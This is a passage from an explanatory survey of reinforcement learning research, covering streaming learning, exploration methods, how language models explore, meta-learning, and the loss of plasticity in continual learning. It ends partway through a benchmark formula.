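Q-learning originally updated its table after each step and then discarded the experience. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) tested whether deep networks can also learn this way. They reduced the buffers of DQN, PPO and SAC (a popular actor-critic method) to a single transition. They also added neural networks to two older algorithms that had never used a buffer, Q-learning and an actor-critic method.

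All five typically did little better than random play on 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks, even when Elsayed and colleagues tried 30 combinations of settings and picked the best for each task. They call this failure the *stream barrier*. Small and medium buffers didn't overcome it either.

Their solution, Stream-X, adds several parts to the old algorithms:

- *Eligibility traces* keep a fading sum of recent gradients, z ← γλz + g, where g is the latest gradient and λ sets how fast the sum fades. The agent updates its weights in proportion to the TD error times z. In the corridor, with λ = 0.8, the first reward would immediately raise the entries for cells 3, 2 and 1 to 0.5, 0.36 and 0.26. The agent gets the benefit of multi-step returns without storing the steps.
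- *Bounded updates* divide each weight's proposed change, u, by a slowly fading record of the largest recent one, v ← max(βv, |u|). No weight can therefore move by more than the step size α. If the proposed changes jump from 1 to 1,000 and back, the spike does little damage. The drawback is that with β = 0.99, it takes nearly 700 steps for updates to return to full size.
- *Normalisation* rescales the observations, the rewards and the numbers inside each layer. Without a batch to average over, every update feels the full size of a single reward.
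- *Sparse initialisation* starts most connections at zero, so that learning about one input disturbs fewer of the weights that other inputs rely on.

Stream-X often matched agents with buffers, using one group of settings per algorithm. Elsayed and colleagues removed its parts one at a time. In the Atari game Frostbite, performance dropped badly when they removed normalisation or eligibility traces, while in Enduro only removing the bounded updates made much difference. They caution that other combinations might work as well.

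In another test, a simulated four-legged robot walked on a floor that switched between high and low friction every 2 million steps. The streaming agent recovered after each switch and did better on each floor when it returned to it. SAC, which used a buffer of a million transitions, performed far worse after the first switch and never recovered. Old data in the buffer can't fully explain this, because data from the current floor would have replaced all of it halfway through each period.

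Removing the buffer saved a lot of memory but made the program longer. The pseudocode for Stream-Q, the Q-learning version, takes 26 lines and calls four other routines, compared with about ten lines for Q-learning. Stream-Q is still small enough to learn Pong from pixels on a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory, where its win rate rose from about 45% to about 97% over 500,000 steps.

Streaming agents still can't match the data efficiency of agents that use replay. Elsayed and colleagues trained their Atari agents for 200 million frames, 500 times as many as BBF used. Their results suggest that other components can provide the stability that a buffer gives, but an agent that discards each step after one update can't learn from it again.

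Several groups have since worked on the streaming recipe, mostly on choosing the size of each update. The 2024 version limited update sizes with a rule called ObGD. *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the desired change in the network's output and calculates the step size from that. To remove 10% of a TD error, for example, the agent sets the step size to about 0.1 divided by the squared length of the gradient. Elelimy and White (2026), in *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show that if each weight has its own changing step size, the eligibility trace has to include the step sizes. Their agents matched or beat PPO in most environments. *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026) added a recurrent memory, and its agents were competitive with PPO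 on tasks where they had to remember what they saw.

Other work suggests that a strict ban on storage may be unnecessary. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) allows a target network and a small, fixed-size buffer, on the grounds that a device learning by itself can support both. According to *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026), streaming agents have learned simple robot tasks like reaching, but walking on four legs and handling objects remain harder to learn from scratch.

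### Learning in real time

Most tests of reinforcement learning pause the environment while the agent thinks and learns, but a real robot can't pause the world around it. With such pauses, BBF took about 10 hours on half of a powerful graphics processor to learn from less than two hours of play.

Carmack's company, Keen Technologies, built a robot to study this problem. *Physical Atari*, by Javed, Modayil and colleagues including Sutton and Carmack, describes the robot, which uses a camera to view a game on a small screen and three motors to move an ordinary Atari joystick. The whole system costs less than $1,000.

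The joystick responds about 165 milliseconds after the screen changes, not counting the time the network needs to choose an action. The game advances about ten frames in that time, so the latest image doesn't show the effects of the most recent commands. The network therefore also receives a running average of its past actions. To avoid adding more delay, the agent sends each action as soon as it chooses it and learns while it waits for the next image. It makes 7.5 updates per second, compared with BBF's 120 per second of play.

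The robot learned six games in about 145 hours of experiments without human intervention, but people still had to supply some important parts. Printed-style markers on the screen let the robot locate the game through the camera and detect when the agent has earned a reward. A built-in reflex briefly cuts a motor's power when its current gets too high, which protects the robot from damage during exploration. The learning program also has a replay buffer, a target network and 12-step returns. A quarter of each training batch comes from the latest transitions, so the agent doesn't have to wait for them to be sampled from the buffer.

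Javed and colleagues then moved the trained policies to a second robot built the same way. Performance dropped in all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. In Pong and Kangaroo, performance improved when the agent continued learning on the second robot.

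## Exploration: finding rewards worth learning from

The convergence theorem for Q-learning assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, but an agent that explores only by taking occasional random actions can take far too long to find even one reward.

In a shorter version of the earlier 30-choice task, the agent must get 20 two-way choices right in a row to earn a reward of 1, and any mistake ends the episode with no reward. An agent choosing at random succeeds on average once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 episodes, and each extra choice doubles that number.

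If we change the first line of the program so that every entry starts at 1 instead of 0, set α = 1 and remove the random actions, every untried choice looks as good as the reward itself. A wrong choice's value drops to 0 as soon as the agent tries it, and the agent never repeats it, because the correct choice in the same place always has a positive value. There are 20 wrong choices, so the agent reaches the reward by its 21st episode.

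Researchers call this principle *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. It takes almost no code here, but the chain is an easy case because nothing in it is random and the agent can tell the 20 places apart.

### Optimism, posterior sampling and regret

When rewards are random, one bad result doesn't prove that an action is bad. The simplest version of this problem is the *multi-armed bandit*, which has one state and several actions with unknown average rewards. Suppose button A gives 1 point 60% of the time and button B gives 1 point 40% of the time. Researchers measure *regret*, the total reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best action. An agent that presses the buttons at random loses 0.1 points per press on average, or 1,000 points over 10,000 presses.

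The *upper confidence bound* (UCB) rule chooses the button with the largest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of presses and n is the number of times the agent has pressed this button. If A has averaged 0.6 over 100 presses and B has averaged 0.4 over 4, A scores 0.90 and B scores 1.92, so the agent tries B. The bonus for B shrinks as the agent learns more about it. After 10,000 presses, the agent will have pressed B roughly 300 times and lost about 60 points. From then on its regret grows only with the logarithm of t.

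The designer can make the bonus larger or smaller. *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles* (2026) finds that, in a two-action bandit, exploring too little can lose much more reward than exploring too much. An agent that explores too much wastes some presses, but one that explores too little may settle on B after an unlucky start and lose 0.2 points per press from then on.

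Thompson sampling avoids AIXI's failure to explore, and *posterior sampling* applies it to tasks with many steps. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) describes a version in which the agent draws one possible world per episode, follows the best policy for that world until the episode ends, and only then updates its beliefs.

Keeping the same imagined world for a whole episode matters in tasks like the chain, because an agent that drew a new one at every step could head for a distant reward and turn back before reaching it.

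Both approaches have guarantees when the agent can store its knowledge in a table. For a world with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved in 2017 that an optimistic method has a regret of at most about √(HSAT) after a large number of steps T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of steps only doubles this bound, so the bound on average loss per step halves. Doubling the length of the chain also doubles the regret bound, but it makes random search about a million times slower. In 2018 Chi Jin and colleagues showed that Q-learning with a UCB bonus also has a regret bound that grows with √T. Posterior sampling has similar guarantees on average over the worlds the agent considers possible.

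No method can do much better than √(HSAT) in every world of this size. This *lower bound* is a problem for agents that see images, because S is then enormous. Exploring well also can't make up for missing feedback. If the chain gave no sign of a mistake until after the 20th choice, it would be like the combination lock, which AIXI's theory gives no quick way to open either. Even the best search would then need about 524,000 tries on average, instead of at most 21. Agents in large worlds therefore depend on informative feedback, or on knowing which situations are alike.

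### Counting situations that never repeat

An agent that counts how often it has seen each exact image will find almost every image new. Even in a bandit, exploration depends on which actions share a count. If there were 100 copies of button B, the UCB rule would call for testing each one hundreds of times, so the agent would still be mostly exploring after 10,000 presses. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) analyses the regret caused by counting equivalent actions separately, and compares this approach with a rule that gives them one shared count.

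Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced *pseudo-counts* for images in 2016. A model gives the current image a probability ρ, trains on it once, and then gives it a new probability ρ′. The pseudo-count is

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If the model simply counted images and had seen this one once in 100, then ρ = 1/100, ρ′ = 2/101 and N = 1. A model that generalises gives a new image a higher count if it resembles familiar ones. The agent receives a bonus roughly proportional to 1/√N on top of the game's reward.

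Bellemare and colleagues tested this on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to climb ladders, jump over a skull and fetch a key before scoring any points. DQN had scored 0. After 50 million frames, or about ten days of play, an agent with a pseudo-count bonus reached 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, while the same agent without the bonus reached two.

*Random network distillation* (RND), which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the probability model with two networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each image into a list of numbers. The second learns to reproduce those numbers for the images the agent sees. It makes larger errors on unfamiliar images, and the agent receives the error as a bonus. RND averaged about 8,150 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for a human tester, but it needed nearly 2 billion frames,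 more than a year of play.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

Another approach rewards the agent for surprises. The agent predicts the result of its action and receives the prediction error as a bonus. For example, it might earn a bonus for opening a door at first, but not once it has learned how the door works.

This fails when something is impossible to predict. Suppose a television shows 0 or 1 at random each time the agent looks. The best prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is always 0.25. Once the agent can predict everything else, watching television earns the largest bonus.

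Deepak Pathak and colleagues reduced this problem in 2017 by predicting only features that help to identify the agent's own action. Their agent could ignore leaves moving in the wind because its actions don't affect them. But this doesn't help if the agent's actions can cause the noise. When Burda and colleagues added a television to a maze and let the agent switch to a random channel, it learned to find its goal much more slowly. RND copes better with a few repeating channels because the correct output depends only on the current image, but an endless supply of new images could still distract the agent.

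Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed in 1991 that agents should seek *learning progress*, the amount by which their predictions improve. The television's error stays at 0.25 with practice, so the agent gets no reward for watching it. Progress is harder to measure than error, because the agent has to compare noisy estimates of its own performance over time. In 2018 Haber, Mrowca and colleagues gave an agent a "self-model" that tracks the errors of its world model, so the agent can look for objects it doesn't yet understand.

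### Go-Explore and Agent57

Exploration bonuses also disappear as the agent uses them up. Suppose an agent explores the start of a left-hand corridor and then spends a long time in the right-hand one. The start of the left-hand corridor no longer earns a bonus, so the agent has no bonus to lead it back to the unexplored part beyond. Random actions make returning even harder. If 5% of the agent's actions are random, it has a 0.6% chance of completing a 100-step route without a random action.

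Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, remembers places and goes back to them before it explores:

1. It shrinks each screen image to a coarse picture and stores one saved game for each picture.
2. It chooses a saved game, favouring promising or rarely visited places, and reloads it.
3. It acts at random for a while and saves any new places it reaches.
4. After many repetitions, it trains a policy on the best routes so that the policy also works when the game varies.

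Go-Explore averaged about 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge. When people also supplied code to track the character's position, room and keys, the average rose to about 650,000. The exploration loop is very short, but it reloads saved games, which requires a simulator. A 2021 version instead learned a policy for returning to a chosen place, which could also work without a simulator.

In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat the human score on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. It received one bonus for images that were new over its whole training, measured by random network distillation (RND), and another for situations new to the current episode. It learned 32 policies, some of which explored more than others, and a bandit algorithm chose which to use. It scored about 9,350 on Montezuma's Revenge.

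Agent57 needed about 78 billion frames, or 41 years of continuous play, to pass the human score on its slowest game. A 2022 successor, MEME, did the same with 390 million frames, or 75 days. The human tester had only two hours of practice per game, but already knew what keys, ladders and skulls usually mean, knowledge the agents lacked when they started.

### Exploring before there is a task

An agent can also explore to collect useful data before it receives any reward. *Exploration Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (2025) trains a world model across many virtual environments, using data from an AutoExplore Agent. This agent goes where the world model is most uncertain and needs no reward from the environment. An agent that acts at random can also provide training data, but it sees only what it reaches by chance.

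Uncertainty is only one possible guide to exploration. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compares it with *empowerment*, which measures how much control an agent has over what happens next. An agent in a room with four open exits can choose among four outcomes, which is 2 bits of control. If all the exits are locked, it has 0 bits. The random television also offers 0 bits, because the agent can't choose the picture. But an agent that seeks only control might stay in the room with four exits without using them. The paper argues that agents need to balance curiosity and control, and studies the balance in a tabular agent and in Dreamer.

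Language-model agents can explore more simply. The Decoder's *Meta and Ohio State unveil early experience as a new training method* describes agents that try alternatives to an expert's recorded actions and observe the results. For example, an agent might click a different link and learn to predict the page that appears. This works without a reward, but exploration starts from situations the expert has already reached.

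### How well language models explore

A pretrained language model may explore badly even if it can explain the UCB rule for bandits. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris et al., 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a bandit with five buttons. The best button paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button altogether in more than 60% of 500-round runs.

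Only one of the many set-ups worked well. In it, GPT-4 received a hint that exploration was important, an instruction to reason step by step, and, instead of the raw history, a summary of how many times it had pressed each button and each button's average reward. The same set-up failed without this summary, so in effect the model relied on a few lines of ordinary code to tally its results.

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei et al., 2026) tested newer models on search problems with tempting dead ends. In one, the model must find the highest point of a hidden curve with one tall, narrow peak and seven low ones. It can check the height at 48 points. A simple program uses 80% of its checks on points spread across the whole range and the rest near the best point so far. It reached 97% of the maximum height on average, while GPT-5, with its reasoning effort set to minimal, reached 72%.

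In another problem, the model had to search a branching tree in which some paths started well but led nowhere. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with 48 checks. When JafariRaviz and colleagues split the checks into four independent runs of 12 and kept the best result, it scored 0.94. One run could have checked the same places, so splitting the budget can't help an ideal searcher. It helped GPT-5 because a single long run tended to commit to one path too early.

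Extended reasoning helps language models draw conclusions from evidence more than it helps them choose which evidence to gather. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre et al., 2026) measured these two skills separately with a game. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then tries to identify the unusual one. Extended reasoning reduced the losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced the losses from poor choices of button by only 3.0. Some models matched or beat people at drawing conclusions, but every model was, on average, worse than people at choosing which buttons to press.

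Pretrained knowledge can also stop a model from exploring. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave the actions in a bandit task meaningful names. Informative names made models explore less, which helped when the names matched the rewards but did severe damage when they didn't. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) describes a different failure, in which agents consistently find unexpected, relevant information but ignore it.

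One remedy is to have language models carry out the steps of a classic exploration algorithm. Arumugam and Griffiths did this with posterior sampling. One model records what the agent has learned and what is still uncertain, a second proposes a world consistent with these notes, and a third acts as if that world were real. They tested this on a lock with 720 possible codes, giving the agent eight attempts and feedback on each digit. The agent explored more effectively than three other designs for language-model agents, even though it wasn't prompted to explore.

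Their agent had more trouble when actions had random effects. In a three-state river where swimming upstream often fails, it did badly with GPT-4o, but with o1-mini, a stronger reasoning model, it matched ordinary posterior sampling. Its planning failed again on a longer river. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and o1-mini, so the tests with them probably understate what current models can do.

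### Generating new tasks

An agent that has mastered all its tasks needs new ones to keep learning. *Open-ended* systems are meant to keep generating them. POET, introduced by Rui Wang and colleagues in 2019, created obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. It made new courses by randomly changing existing ones, and kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also moved walkers between courses, since a skill learned on one sometimes solved another. Some of the resulting courses were too hard for walkers to learn by training on them directly.

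A common measure of a task's usefulness is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success. It is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and about 0.01 when it succeeds 99% or 1% of the time. If the agent makes eight attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, it has a 92% chance of failing them all and having no success to learn from.

Andrew Zhao and colleagues used a similar idea in their 2025 system Absolute Zero. One language model both writes and solves programming puzzles, and a computer checks the answers by running the code. The model gets a larger reward for writing puzzles it rarely solves, but no reward for puzzles it always or never solves. *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (2025) turns a model's earlier answers into new tasks, so a single question can produce many exercises. In each task the model has to improve an earlier answer, and the program favours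 answers the model is likely to learn most from.

These systems reduce the number of tasks that people have to write, but they still rely on things people have built. POET could only vary its obstacle courses, and Absolute Zero needs a pretrained model and a programming language. A score like p(1 − p) also doesn't measure whether a task is worth learning. Guessing a coin toss has p = 0.5, so it gets the highest possible score even though, as with the noisy television, the agent can't learn to predict the outcome.

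### Learning how to explore

If reward is enough, an agent might not need a separate exploration method. It could learn to explore because exploring earns more reward across many tasks. AIXI explores for this reason, though it doesn't always explore enough.

In 2016 two groups tested this idea, called *meta-reinforcement learning*, with recurrent networks. The network's input includes its last action and reward. The network keeps its memory across several episodes of one task, and training maximises the total reward from those episodes. The program clears the memory before each new task. Training changes the weights slowly, while the memory lets the network learn quickly within each task.

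Suppose each task has five episodes and two doors, and the same door hides a reward of 1 in every episode. A network that ignores its memory earns 2.5 on average. A network that tries a door and switches if it finds nothing earns 4.5. Maximising total reward across the five episodes therefore trains the network to explore and remember, without a bonus for novelty. If training cleared the memory after every episode, the network could never do better than chance.

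The networks learned to play small bandits about as well as human-designed algorithms. But in experiments by Yan Duan and colleagues, the best classic method still did clearly better with 50 buttons and 500 presses. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that transformers can also learn to explore from the records of other reinforcement learning agents, but that this training tends to be laborious and expensive, and may be specific to one kind of task.

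One obstacle is that the network has to find rewards during training before it can learn how to look for them. If every training task is a 20-choice chain with different correct answers, the network at first succeeds about once in a million episodes, like Q-learning. It needs easier tasks first, such as chains of two or three choices. Evan Liu and colleagues described a related problem in 2021. Suppose a map in another room shows where the reward is, but fetching it takes a whole episode. Fetching the map doesn't lead to more reward until the network can use it, so the network doesn't learn to fetch it and gets no practice using it.

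Learned exploration also depends on the training tasks. If the left-hand door were correct in 999 of 1,000 tasks, a network could get nearly the maximum reward without ever trying the right-hand door. A network that learned to do this would fail in a world where the right-hand door is always correct.

Training on task reward can make exploration worse. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents explore text-based worlds for up to 100 steps without a task, and measured the share of important places, objects and possible actions they discovered. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5%, GPT-4.1 found 49.3%, and three small open models found 22% to 31%. Training one of the small models, Qwen3-4B, on ordinary task rewards lowered its share from 28.5% to 18.8%.

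Ye and colleagues then replaced one in six training runs with a run that rewarded discovery. Qwen3-4B's success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 73.9% to 77.2%, and to 79.5% when it could explore before receiving the task. In failed runs, the share of repeated actions fell from 63% to 25%. This is good evidence against relying on just any task reward to teach exploration, but weaker evidence against meta-learning, because the ordinary training rewarded only success in the current task, not finding information that would help in a later one.

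DeepMind's AdA (2023) is a transformer with memory, trained on a vast range of generated 3D tasks. Training favored tasks at the edge of the agent's ability and rewarded it over repeated attempts at each one. The agent learned to experiment with unfamiliar objects and could solve many new tasks within minutes, about as quickly as people. But the test tasks took place in the same simulated world, with the same kinds of objects and rules. Instead of writing an exploration strategy by hand, DeepMind had to build a world in which the agent could learn one.

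## Continual learning: staying able to learn

An agent that works for years has to keep learning without losing what it already knows. Neural networks can fail at this in two ways. In *catastrophic forgetting*, new learning overwrites old skills. In *loss of plasticity*, the network gradually becomes unable to learn anything new, whether or not it still has its old skills.

A network with two weights is enough to show forgetting. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 0. Task A requires an output of 1 when both inputs are 1, so gradient descent raises both weights to 0.5. Task B then requires an output of 0 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Training on task B lowers w₁ to 0, and the output for task A falls to 0.5. Weights of 0 and 1 would solve both tasks, but training on task B leaves w₂ at 0.5 because the second input is 0.

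*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces the discovery of catastrophic forgetting to 1989 and lists the remedies that researchers tried on deep networks in 2016 and 2017: replaying old examples, discouraging changes to important weights, training the network to reproduce its earlier outputs, and adding new parts for new tasks. A replay buffer protects an old skill only while examples of it remain in the buffer.

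### Why a network stops learning

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for loss of plasticity, which probably reinforce each other:

- *Inactive units.* A typical unit outputs the sum of its weighted inputs if that sum is positive, or 0 otherwise. If the sum becomes negative for every input, the output is always 0. The gradient for the unit's incoming weights is then also 0, so they stop changing.
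- *Growing weights.* If each update moves a weight by at most 0.01, a weight of 0.1 can reach 0 in 10 updates, while a weight of 10 needs 1,000.
- *Falling rank.* The rank of a layer is roughly the number of independent features it produces. If all 500 units output multiples of the same number, the next layer has only one feature to work with.
- *Moving targets.* In reinforcement learning, the targets change with the network's own estimates and the data change with the policy. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) calls reinforcement learning inherently continual for this reason. It suggests that loss of plasticity may explain *primacy bias*, in which early learning harms later learning.

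*AltNet* (2025) says the precise cause of plasticity loss is still unknown, which makes the loss hard to detect directly. Researchers mostly watch for symptoms such as inactive units.

### Two thousand tasks in a row

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, demonstrated the problem most systematically in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They paired up 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to make about half a million small tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 images and took a test on 200 others before moving on to the next pair. The tasks didn't get harder over time, so a drop in test accuracy meant that the network was learning less well.

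The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they performed about the same as or worse than a linear network, which has no hidden layers. Changing the step size affected when the decline began but didn't prevent it.

In another experiment, a network learned to recognise 5 kinds of image, then 10, and so on up to 100. It kept training on the old classes, so forgetting couldn't explain any decline. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, but it fell behind after 40 classes and finished 5% less accurate.

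The result that matters most for reinforcement learning comes from using PPO to train a simulated ant to walk. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, performance got worse with each change. Even when the friction stayed constant, performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become inactive.

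### Continual backpropagation

Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate a network's gradients. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, keeps it and also replaces a few little-used units during training. After each ordinary update, the program does the following in every layer:

1. It updates each unit's usefulness score, u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights). A unit that outputs 2 through weights of 0.5 and −0.3 has a score that tends towards 1.6. With an output of 0.1, the score would tend towards 0.08.
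2. It counts the units that have existed for longer than a minimum number of updates (100 in the ImageNet test). It adds a tiny fraction of that count to a running total.
3. When the total passes 1, it picks the least useful of these older units and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to 0, so the new unit doesn't disturb the network's output.
4. It resets the unit's score and age, and subtracts 1 from the total.

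A new unit starts with a score of 0, so without the minimum age the program would replace it again immediately. In a layer of 512 units with a replacement rate of 1 in 100,000, the program replaces one unit about every 200 updates.

This adds only about ten lines to a training program. It eliminated the loss of plasticity in the 100-class test, and the ant on the unchanging floor kept improving throughout the experiment.

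Dohare and colleagues' results are less clear-cut than their conclusion that sustained deep learning needs a random component in addition to gradient descent. *L2 regularisation*, an old, non-random method that pulls every weight towards 0, kept improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. It also prevented most of the damage when the ant's floor changed. It did worse on the unchanging floor, where it kept the weights so small that the ant couldn't commit to good behaviour. Continual backpropagation needed a little L2 regularisation in the ant tests, because otherwise its performance depended heavily on the settings.

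### How the remedies compare

McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026) argue in *Calibrated Partial Resets* that completely replacing a unit is too abrupt for reinforcement learning. Their method, CPR, moves units only part of the way towards new random weights. Units of average usefulness or below move the maximum fraction, and more useful units move less. If the maximum is 10%, a unit with a usefulness score 10% above average moves about 3.4% of the way, and one 50% above average hardly moves.

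They compared several methods on a sequence of ten robot-arm tasks and a sequence of simplified Atari games. The table gives performance at the end of training, on a different scale for each test.

| Method | What it does | Robot arm | Atari-like games |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPR | Partly resets less useful units | 0.200 | 52.3 |
| ReGraMa | Resets units with small gradients | 0.155 | 15.0 |
| ReDo | Resets units with low activity | 0.137 | 11.5 |
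| Continual backpropagation | Resets units with low scores | 0.100 | 5.8 |
| Shrink and Perturb | Shrinks all weights and adds noise | 0.150 | 3.3 |
| Adam alone | No remedy | 0.167 | 1.9 |
| Muon alone | No remedy | 0.145 | Not reported |

Adam and Muon are ordinary methods for turning gradients into weight updates. On the robot-arm tasks, Adam without any remedy performed better at the end of training than every remedy except CPR, but it had the lowest average over the whole of training. McCutcheon and colleagues designed CPR and ran each method only five times in these tests, so the exact ranking may not hold.

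McCutcheon and colleagues also trained a simulated ant for 400 million steps, changing the friction every 20 million. CPR was the only method with no lasting collapse in any of 15 runs. Continual backpropagation kept the share of inactive units nearly flat but still had collapses, so preventing inactive units evidently isn't enough to prevent collapse. They attribute the collapses to the sudden changes that full resets cause in the weights and gradients.

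Penalizing large weights avoids the disruption caused by resets, including whole-layer resets like BBF's. However, *AltNet* notes that pulling all weights towards 0 can make the fall in rank worse. Some methods therefore pull the weights towards their initial random values instead.

The evidence on normalisation is mixed. Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation, along with Adam and another popular technique, made loss of plasticity worse. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* cites other work in which layer normalisation helped networks stay plastic. The effect probably depends on the kind of normalisation and the task. The same paper had to change continual backpropagation's score because its network used units whose output levels off near −1 and 1, so a large output can mean that a unit has little room left to change.

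### A step size for every weight

Continual backpropagation decides which units to replace, but it still updates the others with the ordinary training method. An agent that could learn how fast each weight should change might protect old knowledge while it learns new things. Sutton's 1992 algorithm IDBD (short for "incremental delta-bar-delta") does this for a linear function. Each weight wᵢ has its own step size αᵢ = e^(βᵢ), and after each example with input xᵢ and error δ the program computes

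βᵢ ← βᵢ + μ δ xᵢ hᵢ

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ δ xᵢ

hᵢ ← hᵢ · max(0, 1 − αᵢxᵢ²) + αᵢ δ xᵢ

The program recalculates αᵢ between the first two lines. The number hᵢ is a fading record of recent changes to the weight, and μ sets how fast the step sizes change. The step size αᵢ rises if the latest error pushes the weight in the same direction as recent changes, because the steps have been too small, and falls if the error pushes the other way.

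Suppose a weight starts at 0 with a step size of 0.1, its input is always 1, and μ = 0.1. The first target is 1, so the weight rises to 0.1 and h becomes 0.1. If the next target is also 1, the error is 0.9 and the step size grows by about 0.9%. If the next target is −1, the error is −1.1 and the step size shrinks by about 1.1%.

In Sutton's original test, only 5 of 20 inputs mattered, and every 20 examples the effect of one of those five changed sign. IDBD learned large step sizes for the five useful inputs and small ones for the rest. Its error was less than half the error with the best single step size.

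Later versions of IDBD made it less sensitive to its settings and extended it to TD learning. Javed, Sutton and a colleague published one version, SwiftTD, in 2024 and tested it on predicting rewards in Atari games. SwiftTD also limits how far one update can go. IDBD is harder to use in larger networks because it is difficult to calculate how a step size affects later errors when the weights are spread over many layers. Memory is a smaller obstacle, since IDBD stores two extra numbers per weight, the same as Adam. Most successes so far involve linear functions or fairly small networks, and no leading AI company has said that it trains its largest models this way.

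Sutton nevertheless called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation in his interview with Sequoia Capital. The *Nature* experiments don't establish this, because they measured how well networks learned new tasks. In the 100-class test, Dohare and colleagues kept the old examples in the training data to set forgetting aside.

### The big world hypothesis

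According to Javed and Sutton's *big world hypothesis* (2024), the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent can't learn everything it needs once and for all and has to stay able to learn. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) explains that an agent may lack the capacity to store the best fixed solution, so it should keep updating an approximate one, which researchers call *tracking*.

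Tracking can help even if the world never changes. Suppose the correct value at position x along a 10-kilometre road is x², and the agent can store only a straight line. The best single line for the whole road is off by about 17 at each end. An agent that keeps adjusting its line to its current position can stay within 1 of the correct value for a kilometre in both directions.

*The World Is Bigger!* also argues that researchers don't need to artificially limit the agent's size, because an agent that is part of its environment always has less capacity than that environment.

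Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, point out that existing tests often change the world in unnatural ways and don't really represent a small agent in a big world. This criticism seems to apply to a test in which the floor suddenly becomes slippery every 2 million steps. Real changes may be more gradual, and many old situations come back.

The hypothesis is plausible, but it leaves open how often an approximation has to change and whether the changes must be in the network's weights. An agent that has fixed weights but keeps revising its written notes is also tracking the world.

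### What Oak Lab wants to build

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in Toronto in July 2026 to build agents that keep learning from experience, following Sutton's OaK architecture. According to *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture* in The Indian Express, the two left Carmack's company to take "a slightly different path" that involves rethinking deep learning entirely. They want algorithms that learn in real time without storing or replaying data. In the long term, they aim to build an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

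At two bytes per weight, a trillion weights take up 2 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 25 Nvidia H100 processors. Together, those processors can draw about 17,500 watts, so the aim requires very different hardware as well as better algorithms.

The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes Sutton as saying that deep learning needs "fundamentally new ideas" instead of "more tweaks". This is more pessimistic than the *Nature* paper, which says that a simple change to backpropagation can preserve plasticity indefinitely. *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026) says the lab hopes to create the 20-watt agent one day. None of this coverage reports results, which is unsurprising for a lab about three months old.

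### The case for frozen models

Most companies that use language models avoid loss of plasticity and the overwriting of old skills by not changing the weights after training. The model can still learn from its *context*, the text it is processing. Surrounding software can also save notes and retrieve them later, and the developer can train a new model every so often.

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) gives evidence that this works. The system it describes turns each completed task into short written rules, using either corrections or only whether the attempt succeeded or failed. With these rules, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 improved over repeated trials, while the same models without them did not. Each model also did better when it used the other's rules. Such sharing would be much harder if the learning were stored in the models' weights. The three researchers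 work for a company that specialises in memory for AI agents.

Independent tests show smaller gains. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave agents sequences of related problems in six fields. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels, and halfway through the labels change. To separate learning from general ability, they ran every system with and without its past experience and calculated

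gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

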